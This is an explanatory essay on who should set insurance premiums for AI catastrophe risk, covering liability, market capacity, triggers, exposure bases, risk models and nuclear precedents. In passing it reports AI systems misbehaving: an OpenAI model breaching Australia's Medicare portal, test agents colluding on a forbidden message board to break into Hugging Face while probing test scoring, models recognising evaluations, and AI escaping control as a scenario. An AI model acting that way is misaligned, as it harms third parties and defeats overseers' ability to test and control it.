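# Who Should Set Insurance Premiums for AI Catastrophe Risk: Agencies, Expert Panels, Markets and Safety Audits

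## Why outsiders might set the premium

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many researchers, and some of the developers, think such a system could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen engineered with a model's help, a collapse of critical infrastructure, or an AI system escaping human control. Several proposals would make each developer pay for that risk in advance, through an insurance premium that rises with the danger its systems create. The money might go to a private insurer, a mutual insurer owned by the developers, or the state. Each of these arrangements requires an estimate of the danger. The developer knows the most about it but also gains the most from a low estimate, so under these proposals someone else would make the estimate.

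### What a premium does

A premium funds an insurer's payouts. It also makes risk costly before any loss occurs, but only if the price depends on the payer's own conduct. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes a fee that did not meet this condition. Operators of American nuclear plants paid the federal government an indemnity fee for each plant, which the government set by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by improving maintenance or training.

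Actuaries build a premium in layers of reasoning that are easy to separate. At the bottom is the pure premium, the expected loss alone: the probability of the covered loss times its size. On top come loads, which are amounts for expenses, for the capital that the insurer must keep available, and for uncertainty. Suppose that a developer buys cover that pays $1 billion if a defined catastrophe happens, and that the best estimate of the yearly probability is 1 in 200. With invented but not absurd figures, the premium might come out like this:

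| Part of the premium | Where it comes from | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pure premium | 1/200 × $1 billion | $5 million |
| Expense load | Staff, brokers, claims handling | $1 million |
| Capital load | $100 million of the insurer's capital, on which investors want 6% | $6 million |
| Uncertainty load | Credible estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 | $3 million |
| Premium | | $15 million |

The uncertainty load compensates the insurer for what economists call ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself. If the probability of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the pure premium would be $1 million. At 1 in 50, it would be $20 million. Car insurers can narrow such a range with data from millions of past accidents. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so whoever chooses the probability determines much of the premium.

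### Why liability alone deters too little

The usual way to make a company pay for harm is to let its victims sue. In theory, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend on safety until another dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar of expected damages. This fails when the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and it ignores the harm it could not pay for when deciding how much to spend on safety.

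Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The measure is worth $10 billion a year to society. A developer that can lose at most $1 trillion saves only $1 billion a year in expected liability. If the measure costs $2 billion a year, a developer considering only its liability will turn it down.

A trillion dollars is roughly the right order of magnitude for the value of the largest developers. When Anthropic floated in November 2026, its offer price valued it at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding and $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It therefore has far more to lose than the small, thinly capitalised firm usually pictured as judgment-proof. But a share price reflects expected future profit, and plaintiffs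 cannot draw on it. If investigators traced a catastrophe to Anthropic's model, much of that value would disappear. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. It had also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, and those counterparties would press their claims alongside the victims. If victims can reach only the cash, the safety measure saves the developer about $130 million a year.

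Trout sees an "extreme judgment-proof problem" with existential catastrophes. Few if any parties would remain afterward to hold accountable, and Trout notes that governments would be no more able to pay than the companies.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil defends liability even for uninsurable harms. He has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller harms that correlate with the uninsurable ones, so that a developer pays after a near miss for the risk of a disaster whose damages it could never pay. Trout objects that this would stretch the law of punitive damages, perhaps past what the US Constitution's due process clause permits. Trout also argues that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that developers would get so noisy a signal that good lawyers might look like a better investment than safety. To set such damages, juries would also have to estimate the probability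 of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is the same estimate needed to set a premium.

A premium avoids the collection problem because the developer pays while it is still solvent, and the charge can reflect the full expected loss even when the actual loss would be more than anyone could pay. For losses that large, the premium is no longer insurance in the usual sense, and Trout accepts that it could equally be called a tax on risk. It would have to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy cover for losses it would never have paid. The public already carries the risk without being paid for it because, Trout argues, no government can credibly promise to refuse relief to the victims of a major disaster or to let a critical industry fail.

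### Why the developer's own estimate is suspect

In the example above, a developer that talked the accepted probability down from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 would save $4 million a year in pure premium on every billion dollars of cover. It could do this without lying, by favouring the low end of the range where defensible estimates differ twentyfold. Trout points out that each developer can also expect its competitors to under-report, so a candid developer would expect to pay more than they do.

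An insurer cannot easily check how risky a model is, because the developer holds the model, the internal test results and the logs of what went wrong. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted partners because it judged the model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction had a real safety reason, but it did not help underwriters assess the risk. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reported that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re then asked how insurers could price the most advanced models if no independent party could examine them.

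Even honest developers may get the estimate wrong. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic conceded that its models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which limits how well it can assess their safety, and that unexpected abilities may go unnoticed until after release. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that the draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Outsiders cannot tell whether that week was typical. An independent estimator would have no motive to shade the estimate, but would find the models just as hard to evaluate.

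Developers also have some choice about when to disclose. In 2026 an OpenAI model got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* mentions the case, as a reported breach of the country's health-system database, among incidents in which experimental systems appeared to defy constraints. According to the reported dates, the intrusion took place in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. That delay of between ten days and six weeks after discovery doesn't prove concealment, since a company needs time to investigate. But whatever the reason for the delay, an insurer that renewed OpenAI's cover on 1 September, relying on what the company had reported to governments, would have set the price without accounting for the incident.

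Developers publish a lot about the dangers of AI, but they have an incentive to understate the probability of a catastrophe, which is needed to set a premium. Anthropic gave nearly a third of its 335-page share filing to risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company about to sell shares has good reason to list every danger it can think of, because the list protects it if investors later sue. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common.

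### The insurance market in late 2026

Private insurers are not offering a price for AI risk at the scale of a catastrophe. If they were, their prices might settle what the premium should be, because underwriters lose money when they price too low and so have good reason to distrust a developer's optimism.

Anthropic made the same point to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. It filed the statement on 26 October 2026, and the regulator declared it effective on 18 November. Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover the exposure (quoted by CBS News). It also described the market for AI-specific cover as "nascent and evolving"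 (quoted by the National Law Review) and said that it might be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms or at all. The prices and limits on offer support these warnings, although lawyers write risk factors and tend to make them gloomy.

The largest AI developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, said George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the top of the specialist market at $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly secured about $300 million for emerging AI risks, though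 Semafor notes that accounts of the figure conflict. Even $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement, which it is funding partly from its own resources, and a catastrophe could cost far more. OpenAI is considering insuring itself with money raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

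Insurers are meanwhile moving to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Most of the AI risk they carry today is "silent", meaning that it sits in general policies that neither promise nor exclude cover for AI losses. The broker Aon puts the silent share above 90%. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites reporting that state commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. These figures overstate how much cover has been lost so far, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and Bloomberg Law describes the actual rollout as limited.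 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

The reluctance has reasons that more competition would not cure. Insurers have long judged new risks against nine criteria known as the Berliner framework. CSIS, drawing on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, finds that generative AI fails three of them outright. (It counts the others under strain as five in one passage and six in another.)

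- The maximum possible loss should be one that the insurer can survive. With AI nobody can say where the maximum lies.
- Losses should happen often enough, and regularly enough, for the insurer to estimate their frequency.
- The insurer should know roughly what the customer knows. Otherwise the riskiest customers buy the most cover (adverse selection), and customers take less care once they have it (moral hazard).

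CSIS regards the information gap as the most fundamental failure and expects closing it to make the others easier to fix. That is plausible for everyday business uses of AI but seems too hopeful for catastrophes, because even perfect knowledge of a model would not reduce the largest loss it could cause or supply a history of catastrophes. Concentration among AI providers adds to the risk of extreme losses. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*), so a defect in one model could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

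Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about the middle of the range. They think insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they build shared data, standards and testing. Several of them, including the lead author, work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast. For extreme losses, even they look beyond the ordinary market to a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Any of these arrangements could collect a premium without a competitive market to set it.

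### Who could set the price instead

A public agency could model the risk itself. Trout and colleagues want supervisors such as Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission or prompt catastrophe scenarios for AI, and CSIS wants a federal standards body to collect incident data. An agency could start from those scenarios and data. Trout had earlier proposed setting fees by regularly surveying experts, including developers, because he doubted that an agency could ever learn enough about the companies whose fees it set.

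The premium could also be based on market prices. Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal if a defined catastrophe occurs. Investors demand a higher yield for taking that risk, so the yield gives some indication of the catastrophe's probability. A prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, would give a probability more directly. Auditors could also score each developer's safety practices, and the insurer could base its price on the score. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers to do such work, and Trout and colleagues suggest a rating schedule like the one American insurers use to grade local fire protection.

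The criteria for comparing them are accuracy, manipulability and capture. Accuracy is how close the estimate is to the true risk. Nobody can measure this directly for an event that has never happened, so the evidence has to come from calibration on other questions, meaning how well an estimator's stated probabilities match how often the events occurred. A premium also has to reflect differences in risk between developers. Charging every developer the same correct average does not reward care, while charging each one double what its risk warrants still does, because safer developers pay proportionately less.

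Manipulation means deliberately changing the estimate, price or score without changing the risk. The useful measure is its cost relative to the premium it would save. A developer that can save $50 million by spending $5 million on misleading trades, or on training a model to pass a known test, has an obvious incentive to do so. Capture is the slower drift of a supposedly independent body towards the interests of those it prices or audits, and it need not involve any single dishonest act. It tends to arise from who pays the body's fees, who appoints its leaders and where its staff expect to work next.

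## Defining the loss that the premium covers

Suppose there are five equally risky frontier developers, and an expert thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year that one of their systems will cause a disaster costing more than $11 billion. Over a decade, her view implies a chance of about 4.9%. For one named developer over one year, it implies 0.1%. If the cover pays only after a court holds that developer liable, and she thinks courts would do so half the time, the chance of a payout is 0.05%. The largest figure is almost a hundred times the smallest, although they all follow from the same opinion about the danger.

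An estimate therefore cannot become a premium until whoever sets the premium has fixed five things:

- the covered event, including how large the loss must be and what the contract excludes
- who must have caused it, and by what standard of proof
- the period, such as a calendar year or the working life of a model
- the layer, which is the band of loss that the cover pays, above a retention that the developer bears itself
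- the exposure base, which is the measured quantity (training compute, say, or revenue) to which the insurer applies a rate

In a sample survey question from Trout's proposal, experts estimate how likely disaster D is within time t for a system trained with computing power x. The question specifies the event, the period and the exposure base, but two experts could still disagree because only one of them counts disasters in which a criminal misused the system. The covered loss also depends on the policy's exclusions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists war-like acts and critical infrastructure failure among the exclusions in existing policies. If AI policies copied these exclusions, they would not cover a state's use of a developer's model to bring down a power grid, and even an accurate premium would leave that risk out.

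### Choosing the exposure base

The exposure base determines how a developer can cut its bill without becoming any safer.

| Exposure base | Ways to pay less | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute per training run | Train smaller or fewer models | Weak security, careless release, heavy use |
| Revenue | Cut prices, or keep a model in-house | Free, internal and experimental use |
| Usage (requests or tokens) | Serve fewer requests, or undercount them | The difference between harmless and dangerous requests |

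Trout prefers effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. A government agency would estimate the factor. If a new technique lets developers reach the same capability with half the operations, the agency has to double the factor, or the charge falls while the danger stays the same. The main advantage of this base is that the developer faces the charge when it decides whether to train the model. But a fee per training run has to cover everything the model might do afterwards. If the risk is 0.5% a year, a model in service for three years carries a total risk of about 1.5%, and a stolen copy could stay in use for much longer.

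Compute is also similar to power output, on which the American government mistakenly based its nuclear fee. Trout avoids this mistake by letting the fee vary between developers as well as with compute. But only developers above a compute threshold would have to join, so some would have reason to stay just below it.

For businesses that deploy AI agents, Trout and colleagues call revenue a crude proxy, because a firm with one document summariser may earn as much as a firm running fleets of customer-service agents. They prefer to meter usage, as some car insurers record driving. That makes sense for everyday losses, which should grow with the number of interactions. Catastrophic risk may not, because one exchange with a capable attacker could matter more than a billion customer-service chats. The developer would also control the measurement of usage. Revenue looks like an even worse proxy for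 developers, since an experimental system like the one that reportedly got into the Medicare portal may earn nothing.

Compute is probably the best of the three for sizing a catastrophe premium, since it at least tracks capability.

### What makes the cover pay

A trigger is the condition in the contract that must be met for the cover to pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, considers three: damages awarded by a court, a measured event, and total losses across the industry.

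The court trigger resembles the indemnity trigger in a catastrophe bond, which pays according to the sponsor's actual losses. An indemnity trigger can take months or years to resolve, according to Artemis, a publication on the catastrophe bond market, whereas a trigger based on a physical measurement such as wind speed can take days. Sponsors accept the delay because an indemnity trigger has little basis risk, the risk that the cover fails to pay when they have suffered a loss. Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) found that indemnity triggers were by far the most widely used type, even though an insurer with such cover may become less careful about the policies it writes and the claims it pays.

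With a court trigger, a developer's premium depends on harm traced to that developer, which gives it an incentive to reduce that harm. But if better lawyers halve the chance of an adverse judgment, they also halve the pure premium, just as halving the danger would. The contract must also specify whether a settlement counts as an award. If settlements don't count, victims and the developer may both prefer to fight a case they would otherwise have settled.

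A parametric trigger pays out when a measured event occurs. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above a set threshold. Such a policy pays quickly, but someone must choose measurements that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A system might acquire a lot of computing power and do little harm with it, while a terrorist who releases a pathogen designed with a model's help would never set off that trigger. The developer would have a reason to keep its systems below the threshold, which is useful only to the extent that the threshold tracks the danger. It would also have a reason to influence the measurement.

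An index trigger pays when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a set level. Nobody has to prove which company was responsible, but each company gains less from reducing its own risk. Suppose five developers share $10 billion of cover, each adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a payout, and they split the $100 million pure premium equally. If one of them halves its own risk, the total premium falls to $90 million and that developer saves $2 million. With separate cover, it would have saved $10 million. AI Frontiers suggests restoring the incentive by tying each developer's premium to an independent safety score. That could work, but the differences between developers' premiums would then depend almost entirely on the score.

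AI Frontiers also suggests a hybrid, in which money moves into escrow after a measured event and a court later confirms liability. This would secure the money early, though victims would still wait for the judgment. A slow payout need not weaken deterrence, because the developer pays its premium before any disaster, but it could defeat a fund meant for emergency relief. Anyone forecasting the trigger would also have to wait years to check the forecast against the outcome.

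### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In June 2017 the World Bank sold the first pandemic bonds, which it promised would get emergency money to the world's poorest countries quickly. According to Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017), a World Bank official said that such a facility could have mobilised about $100 million for the West African Ebola outbreak by July 2014, three months before money began to flow on that scale.

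The World Bank (2017) sold $225 million of Class A bonds, paying 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and $95 million of riskier Class B bonds, paying 11.1 points above it. Swaps, which are contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond, brought the cover to $425 million. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- at least 250 cases in the running total, and 250 deaths in eligible countries
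- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- confirmed cases above 20% of the total
- more than one country affected, each with at least 20 deaths
- exponential growth of cases in eligible countries

The modelling firm AIR Worldwide checked the growth condition against World Health Organization data. On 9 April 2020 it reported that the outbreak had not met the condition. Gulf Times noted this when more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. A week after its first report, AIR reported that the outbreak had met the condition as of 31 March. Each week's calculation also needed data from the following week, and the report came three days after that.

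The swaps paid the first $63.34 million on 24 April, and the bonds paid the remaining $132.51 million on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page. Eligible countries had reported 4,653 cases when the outbreak met the conditions. By 24 April they had reported 35,195, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). The last of the money did not reach the 64 beneficiary countries until September.

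The total of $195.84 million was the most the contract allowed for a coronavirus. Class B paid its full $150 million in bonds and swaps, but Class A could pay only 16.67% of its $275 million. The contract therefore paid less than half its cover for a pandemic that disrupted most of the world.

The bonds paid out more than the $107.2 million that donors had spent on premiums. But Conor Meenan, a specialist at the Centre for Disaster Protection, points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that they might easily not have paid if reported cases had followed a slightly different path. He attributes much of the delay and complexity to the growth condition. He suspects it was included partly because of cost, since every added condition lowers the probability of a payout and therefore the premium.

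That matters for AI because a developer could ask for the same kind of saving. If a dozen technical conditions halve the chance that the trigger fires, they also halve the pure premium, but the chance of a catastrophe is unchanged. The World Bank could base its thresholds on records of past outbreaks, whereas anyone writing an AI trigger would have to guess what an event that has never happened would look like. That is a reason to use few conditions and define the event broadly.

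### Showing that a model caused the loss

Unless the cover uses an industry index, someone has to trace the disaster to a particular developer. Trout and colleagues propose that investigators reconstruct ordinary accidents from logs of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and intermediate decisions. Investigators could separate a fault in the underlying model from a customer's mistake by rerunning the same prompts on the bare model and checking the customer's instructions and data. Even good logs can have gaps, because if hidden text on a web page diverted the agent, for example, the page may have changed by the time anyone looks. Examining the model's internal processing might reveal more, but Trout and colleagues doubt this will be practical soon.

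Causation is harder to establish for catastrophes. Suppose police arrest someone who released a pathogen and find that he had consulted two developers' models and a shelf of published papers. Investigators may be unable to tell whether he would have failed without the first model, and if he could have succeeded with either model alone, neither was necessary. The contract could instead cover losses in which a model gave help that its developer had committed to block. Investigators could check that more easily, but developers would then have a reason to commit to less.

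Trout would make developers strictly and exclusively liable, since they can prevent the harm most cheaply. Nobody would then have to divide the blame between a developer and its customers. Investigators would still need to identify the developer, often from logs that the developer holds. If a developer's logs are missing, the contract should presume that it is responsible, because otherwise keeping poor records would lower its premium.

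### One event or many

Insurance contracts often contain aggregation clauses, which determine when several linked losses count as one. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Courts look for unity of time and place, a test that helps little when copies of the same model fail in thousands of places over several months.

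The way a contract defines an event can determine whether it pays anything. Suppose a contract covers up to $10 billion per event above a retention of $1 billion, and criminals exploit one flaw in a model to carry out 20 attacks, each costing $800 million. If the attacks count as one event, the loss is $16 billion and the contract pays the full $10 billion. If they count as 20 events, each loss falls below the retention and the contract pays nothing. For two attacks costing $11 billion each, counting them separately would instead raise the payout from $10 billion to $20 billion, unless the contract also limited the total for the year.

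Trout and colleagues suggest naming the unifying factor directly, for instance by stating whether losses from similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss. For catastrophe cover, a shared flaw in one developer's model seems the natural factor. The estimators need to see the wording before they give a probability.

### Losses above the layer

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes coverage limits in bounding the insurer's maximum loss. But a premium for capped cover reflects only the layer of losses that the policy covers. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone, more than 1,000 times a $10 billion layer.

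The cap also affects which safety measures are worth buying. A developer pays a lower premium if it makes covered disasters rarer, but not if it finds a way to stop a $20 billion disaster from growing into a $2 trillion one, because either would exhaust the layer. If a covered event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and one such event in a hundred grows into a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss above the layer is about $500 million a year, compared with $50 million within it.

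No one could collect on an insurance policy or a market contract after human extinction. Trout and colleagues think that insuring risks correlated with extinction may still help to control the risk of extinction. Whether it does depends on the safeguards. Better monitoring of AI agents might reduce both kinds of risk, but screening customers for bioterrorists would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control.

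Whether to charge for losses above the layer is therefore a separate and largely political decision. Under Trout's scheme, a government agency would value the harm in each disaster scenario. At $1 million for each of 8 billion lives, a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would add $8 billion to the yearly charge, and no one could check that probability against past events. The case for charging is still strong, because liability deters these losses least. But a legislature that wants such a charge should set it openly as a tax, separate from the premium. Otherwise a dispute over the value of human survival could delay the pricing of a $10 billion layer.

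### An illustrative case

The later calculations use one case with invented figures. A single developer buys one year of cover for a $10 billion layer above a $1 billion retention. The case assumes that any covered event causes a loss of at least $11 billion, which exhausts the layer, and that the cover pays for at most one event. At an annual probability of 0.5%, the pure premium is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million. If the developer processed 500 trillion tokens in the year, a usage-based rate would be 10 cents per million tokens.

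Real losses would not always exhaust the layer. If half of the covered events used only half of it, the same probability would give a pure premium of $37.5 million. Assuming that every event exhausts the layer simplifies the calculation, because each change of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated probability then changes the pure premium by $10 million.

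## An actuarial agency that models the risk

The 0.5% in the illustrative case was an assumption. A public agency would have to derive its figure without any past catastrophes to count. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with reactor meltdowns in the 1970s. They listed the ways a meltdown could happen, split each one into steps for which they had some evidence, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps.

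### Building the estimate

Engineers model this kind of risk with two types of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and follows the branches forward to see which sequences end in disaster. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that when the two are combined, the event tree sets out the sequence and fault trees supply the probability that each safety system in it fails.

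Suppose the agency is modelling attackers who use a developer's model to black out a large region. With invented figures, the sequence might look like this:

| Step | Estimate | Where evidence might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year using this model | 2 | Intelligence reports, banned accounts |
| The attackers get past the model's safeguards | 30% | Adversarial testing |
| They reach a utility's control systems | 20% | Trials on replica networks |
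| They black out a large region | 10% | Grid simulations |
| Losses pass $11 billion before power returns | 15% | Past blackouts |

Multiplying the column gives 0.0018, or about 0.18% a year. The 30% could come from a small fault tree. If attackers have a 20% chance of tricking the model into helping and an independent 12.5% chance of obtaining a stolen copy, the chance that at least one route works is 20% + 12.5%, minus the 2.5% chance that both work, which is 30%.

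This scenario contributes $18 million to the pure premium for the $10 billion layer. If an engineered pathogen adds 0.12% and a system that escapes its developer's control adds 0.20%, the total is 0.5% and the pure premium is $50 million. The total leaves out scenarios nobody thought of, so it will tend to be too low.

Errors in the percentages also compound. If the agency has set each of the four at half its true value, the real probability is 16 times higher, and the scenario should cost $288 million. Each percentage also has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. If half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 19% of the time, while the rest pass each step 1% of the time, the average for either step is 10%. Multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance of passing both steps, but the true figure is 1.8%, because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly the skilled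 ones.

The agency could estimate the size of the loss with a method from terrorism insurance, which Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose applying to AI catastrophes. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but small insurers have been required to answer since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant ones do. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, estimated losses were more than $240 billion. The exercise estimates what a disaster would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is, which is the harder half of the agency's problem.

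### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Few people have tried to put numbers on such trees for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, outlines two approaches that the field builds on. The scenario-based one comes from a group led by SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, each one's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

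Their worked example concerns gangs of about ten people who hold small and medium-sized companies to ransom. Without help from AI, the estimate is 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. To estimate the number of gangs, the team assumed there were 700 affiliates of ransomware groups and multiplied that by a series of rough shares, such as the proportion that attack companies of this size. The plausible range for the number of gangs was 1 to 40.

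The team then linked each quantity to one of two benchmarks: a set of hacking-competition problems or a set of real software flaws. Experts estimated how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI system able to solve problems up to a given difficulty. Nine people did this for the ransomware case. For the other eight, the team used a language model playing five different experts, and it ran the same simulated panel on the ransomware case as a comparison. A computer drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated experts' estimates:

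| AI available to the ransomware gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every problem in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For current AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

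Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and an agency would have further reasons for caution. The models estimate the average yearly damage to all victims from all AI systems, but to set a premium, an agency needs to know the chance that one developer's system causes a single loss above $11 billion. Data on a ransomware attack costing $0.8 million is little help in estimating that chance. The researchers acknowledge that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling.

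The method can also produce artefacts. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the skewed figures for attacks without AI, and that alone lowered the average. An agency that set premiums from these results would have given developers a discount because of a statistical artefact. It would also have relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated the experts and is made by Anthropic, one of the companies that would pay the premium.

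Estimates like these become outdated quickly. The team set its "current" level six months before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, the model it restricted because of its hacking ability. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so it could double three times during a one-year policy.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) extends the method to biological misuse, but takes a different approach to the risks of AI that automates AI research. The SaferAI method starts by counting attackers. When an AI system escapes control, there may be no attacker to count, so the first step of the tree may have no obvious source of data.

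### The nuclear record

This kind of modelling has been tested in nuclear power for fifty years. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. It used fault and event trees for two American plants to estimate the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in March 1979, when American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total.

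That accident alone does not refute the estimate. American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years without another core melting, and at the study's rate there was a 22% chance of at least one accident in that time. The worldwide record fits the estimate less well. Power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011, which implies 0.7 accidents at the study's rate. There were three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), which destroyed or badly damaged five reactors. At the study's rate, the chance of three or more was about 4%. The comparison is harsh on the study, since Chernobyl's design was very different from the plants it covered, but it suggests that the true rate is around four times the estimate.

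Fukushima also shows why multiplying the probabilities of individual failures can understate risk. One tsunami flooded the backup power of several reactors at once, so the failures were not independent. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so their failures would not be independent either.

The study ranked dangers better than it measured them. It found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. At Three Mile Island, for example, coolant escaped through a stuck valve and the operators misread the situation. This is encouraging because premiums can still reward care when their overall level is off by a factor of four, as long as the agency gets the differences in risk roughly right.

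### Near misses

An agency can also use near misses to estimate how often covered losses will occur. It multiplies the frequency of near misses by the chance that one would have become a covered loss.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack after exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

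The agency should count this intrusion as one event, since the 700 agents were acting together. Suppose its reviewers decide that such an intrusion had a 1 in 500 chance of growing into a loss of more than $11 billion, perhaps by spreading to companies that run software from the site. At one such event a year, the annual chance of a covered loss is 0.2%, the same as the figure for an escaped system in the worked estimate. But a single event in a year is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. The 1 in 500 figure is also a judgement, and a reviewer could defend 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

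Nuclear engineers have also tried this. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Charles Kukielka of Oak Ridge National Laboratory analysed near misses at American plants between 1969 and 1979, and estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per thousand reactor-years. That rate implies between 8 and 20 more accidents in the United States since then, but there have been none. Improvements operators made after Three Mile Island explain part of the gap. Still, the fault-tree estimates seem to have been too low and the near-miss estimates too high, so an agency would do well to use both methods.

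Near misses are useful only if developers report them, and a premium that rises with each report discourages reporting. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a separate voluntary, anonymised database like NASA's for aviation. The agency could use anonymous reports to improve its estimate for the industry, but not to set an individual developer's premium. For that it would need compulsory reports, with a penalty for concealment well above the extra premium from an honest report.

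### Simple formulas

The agency could skip the modelling and apply a formula, as the US government did under the Price-Anderson Act, which charged nuclear plants $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. A large plant of 3,000 megawatts therefore paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of government indemnity. If the fee was meant to cover the expected loss, it implied that the chance of a full payout was about 1 in 5,600 a year. A formula always implies a probability estimate like this, but nobody has to justify it.

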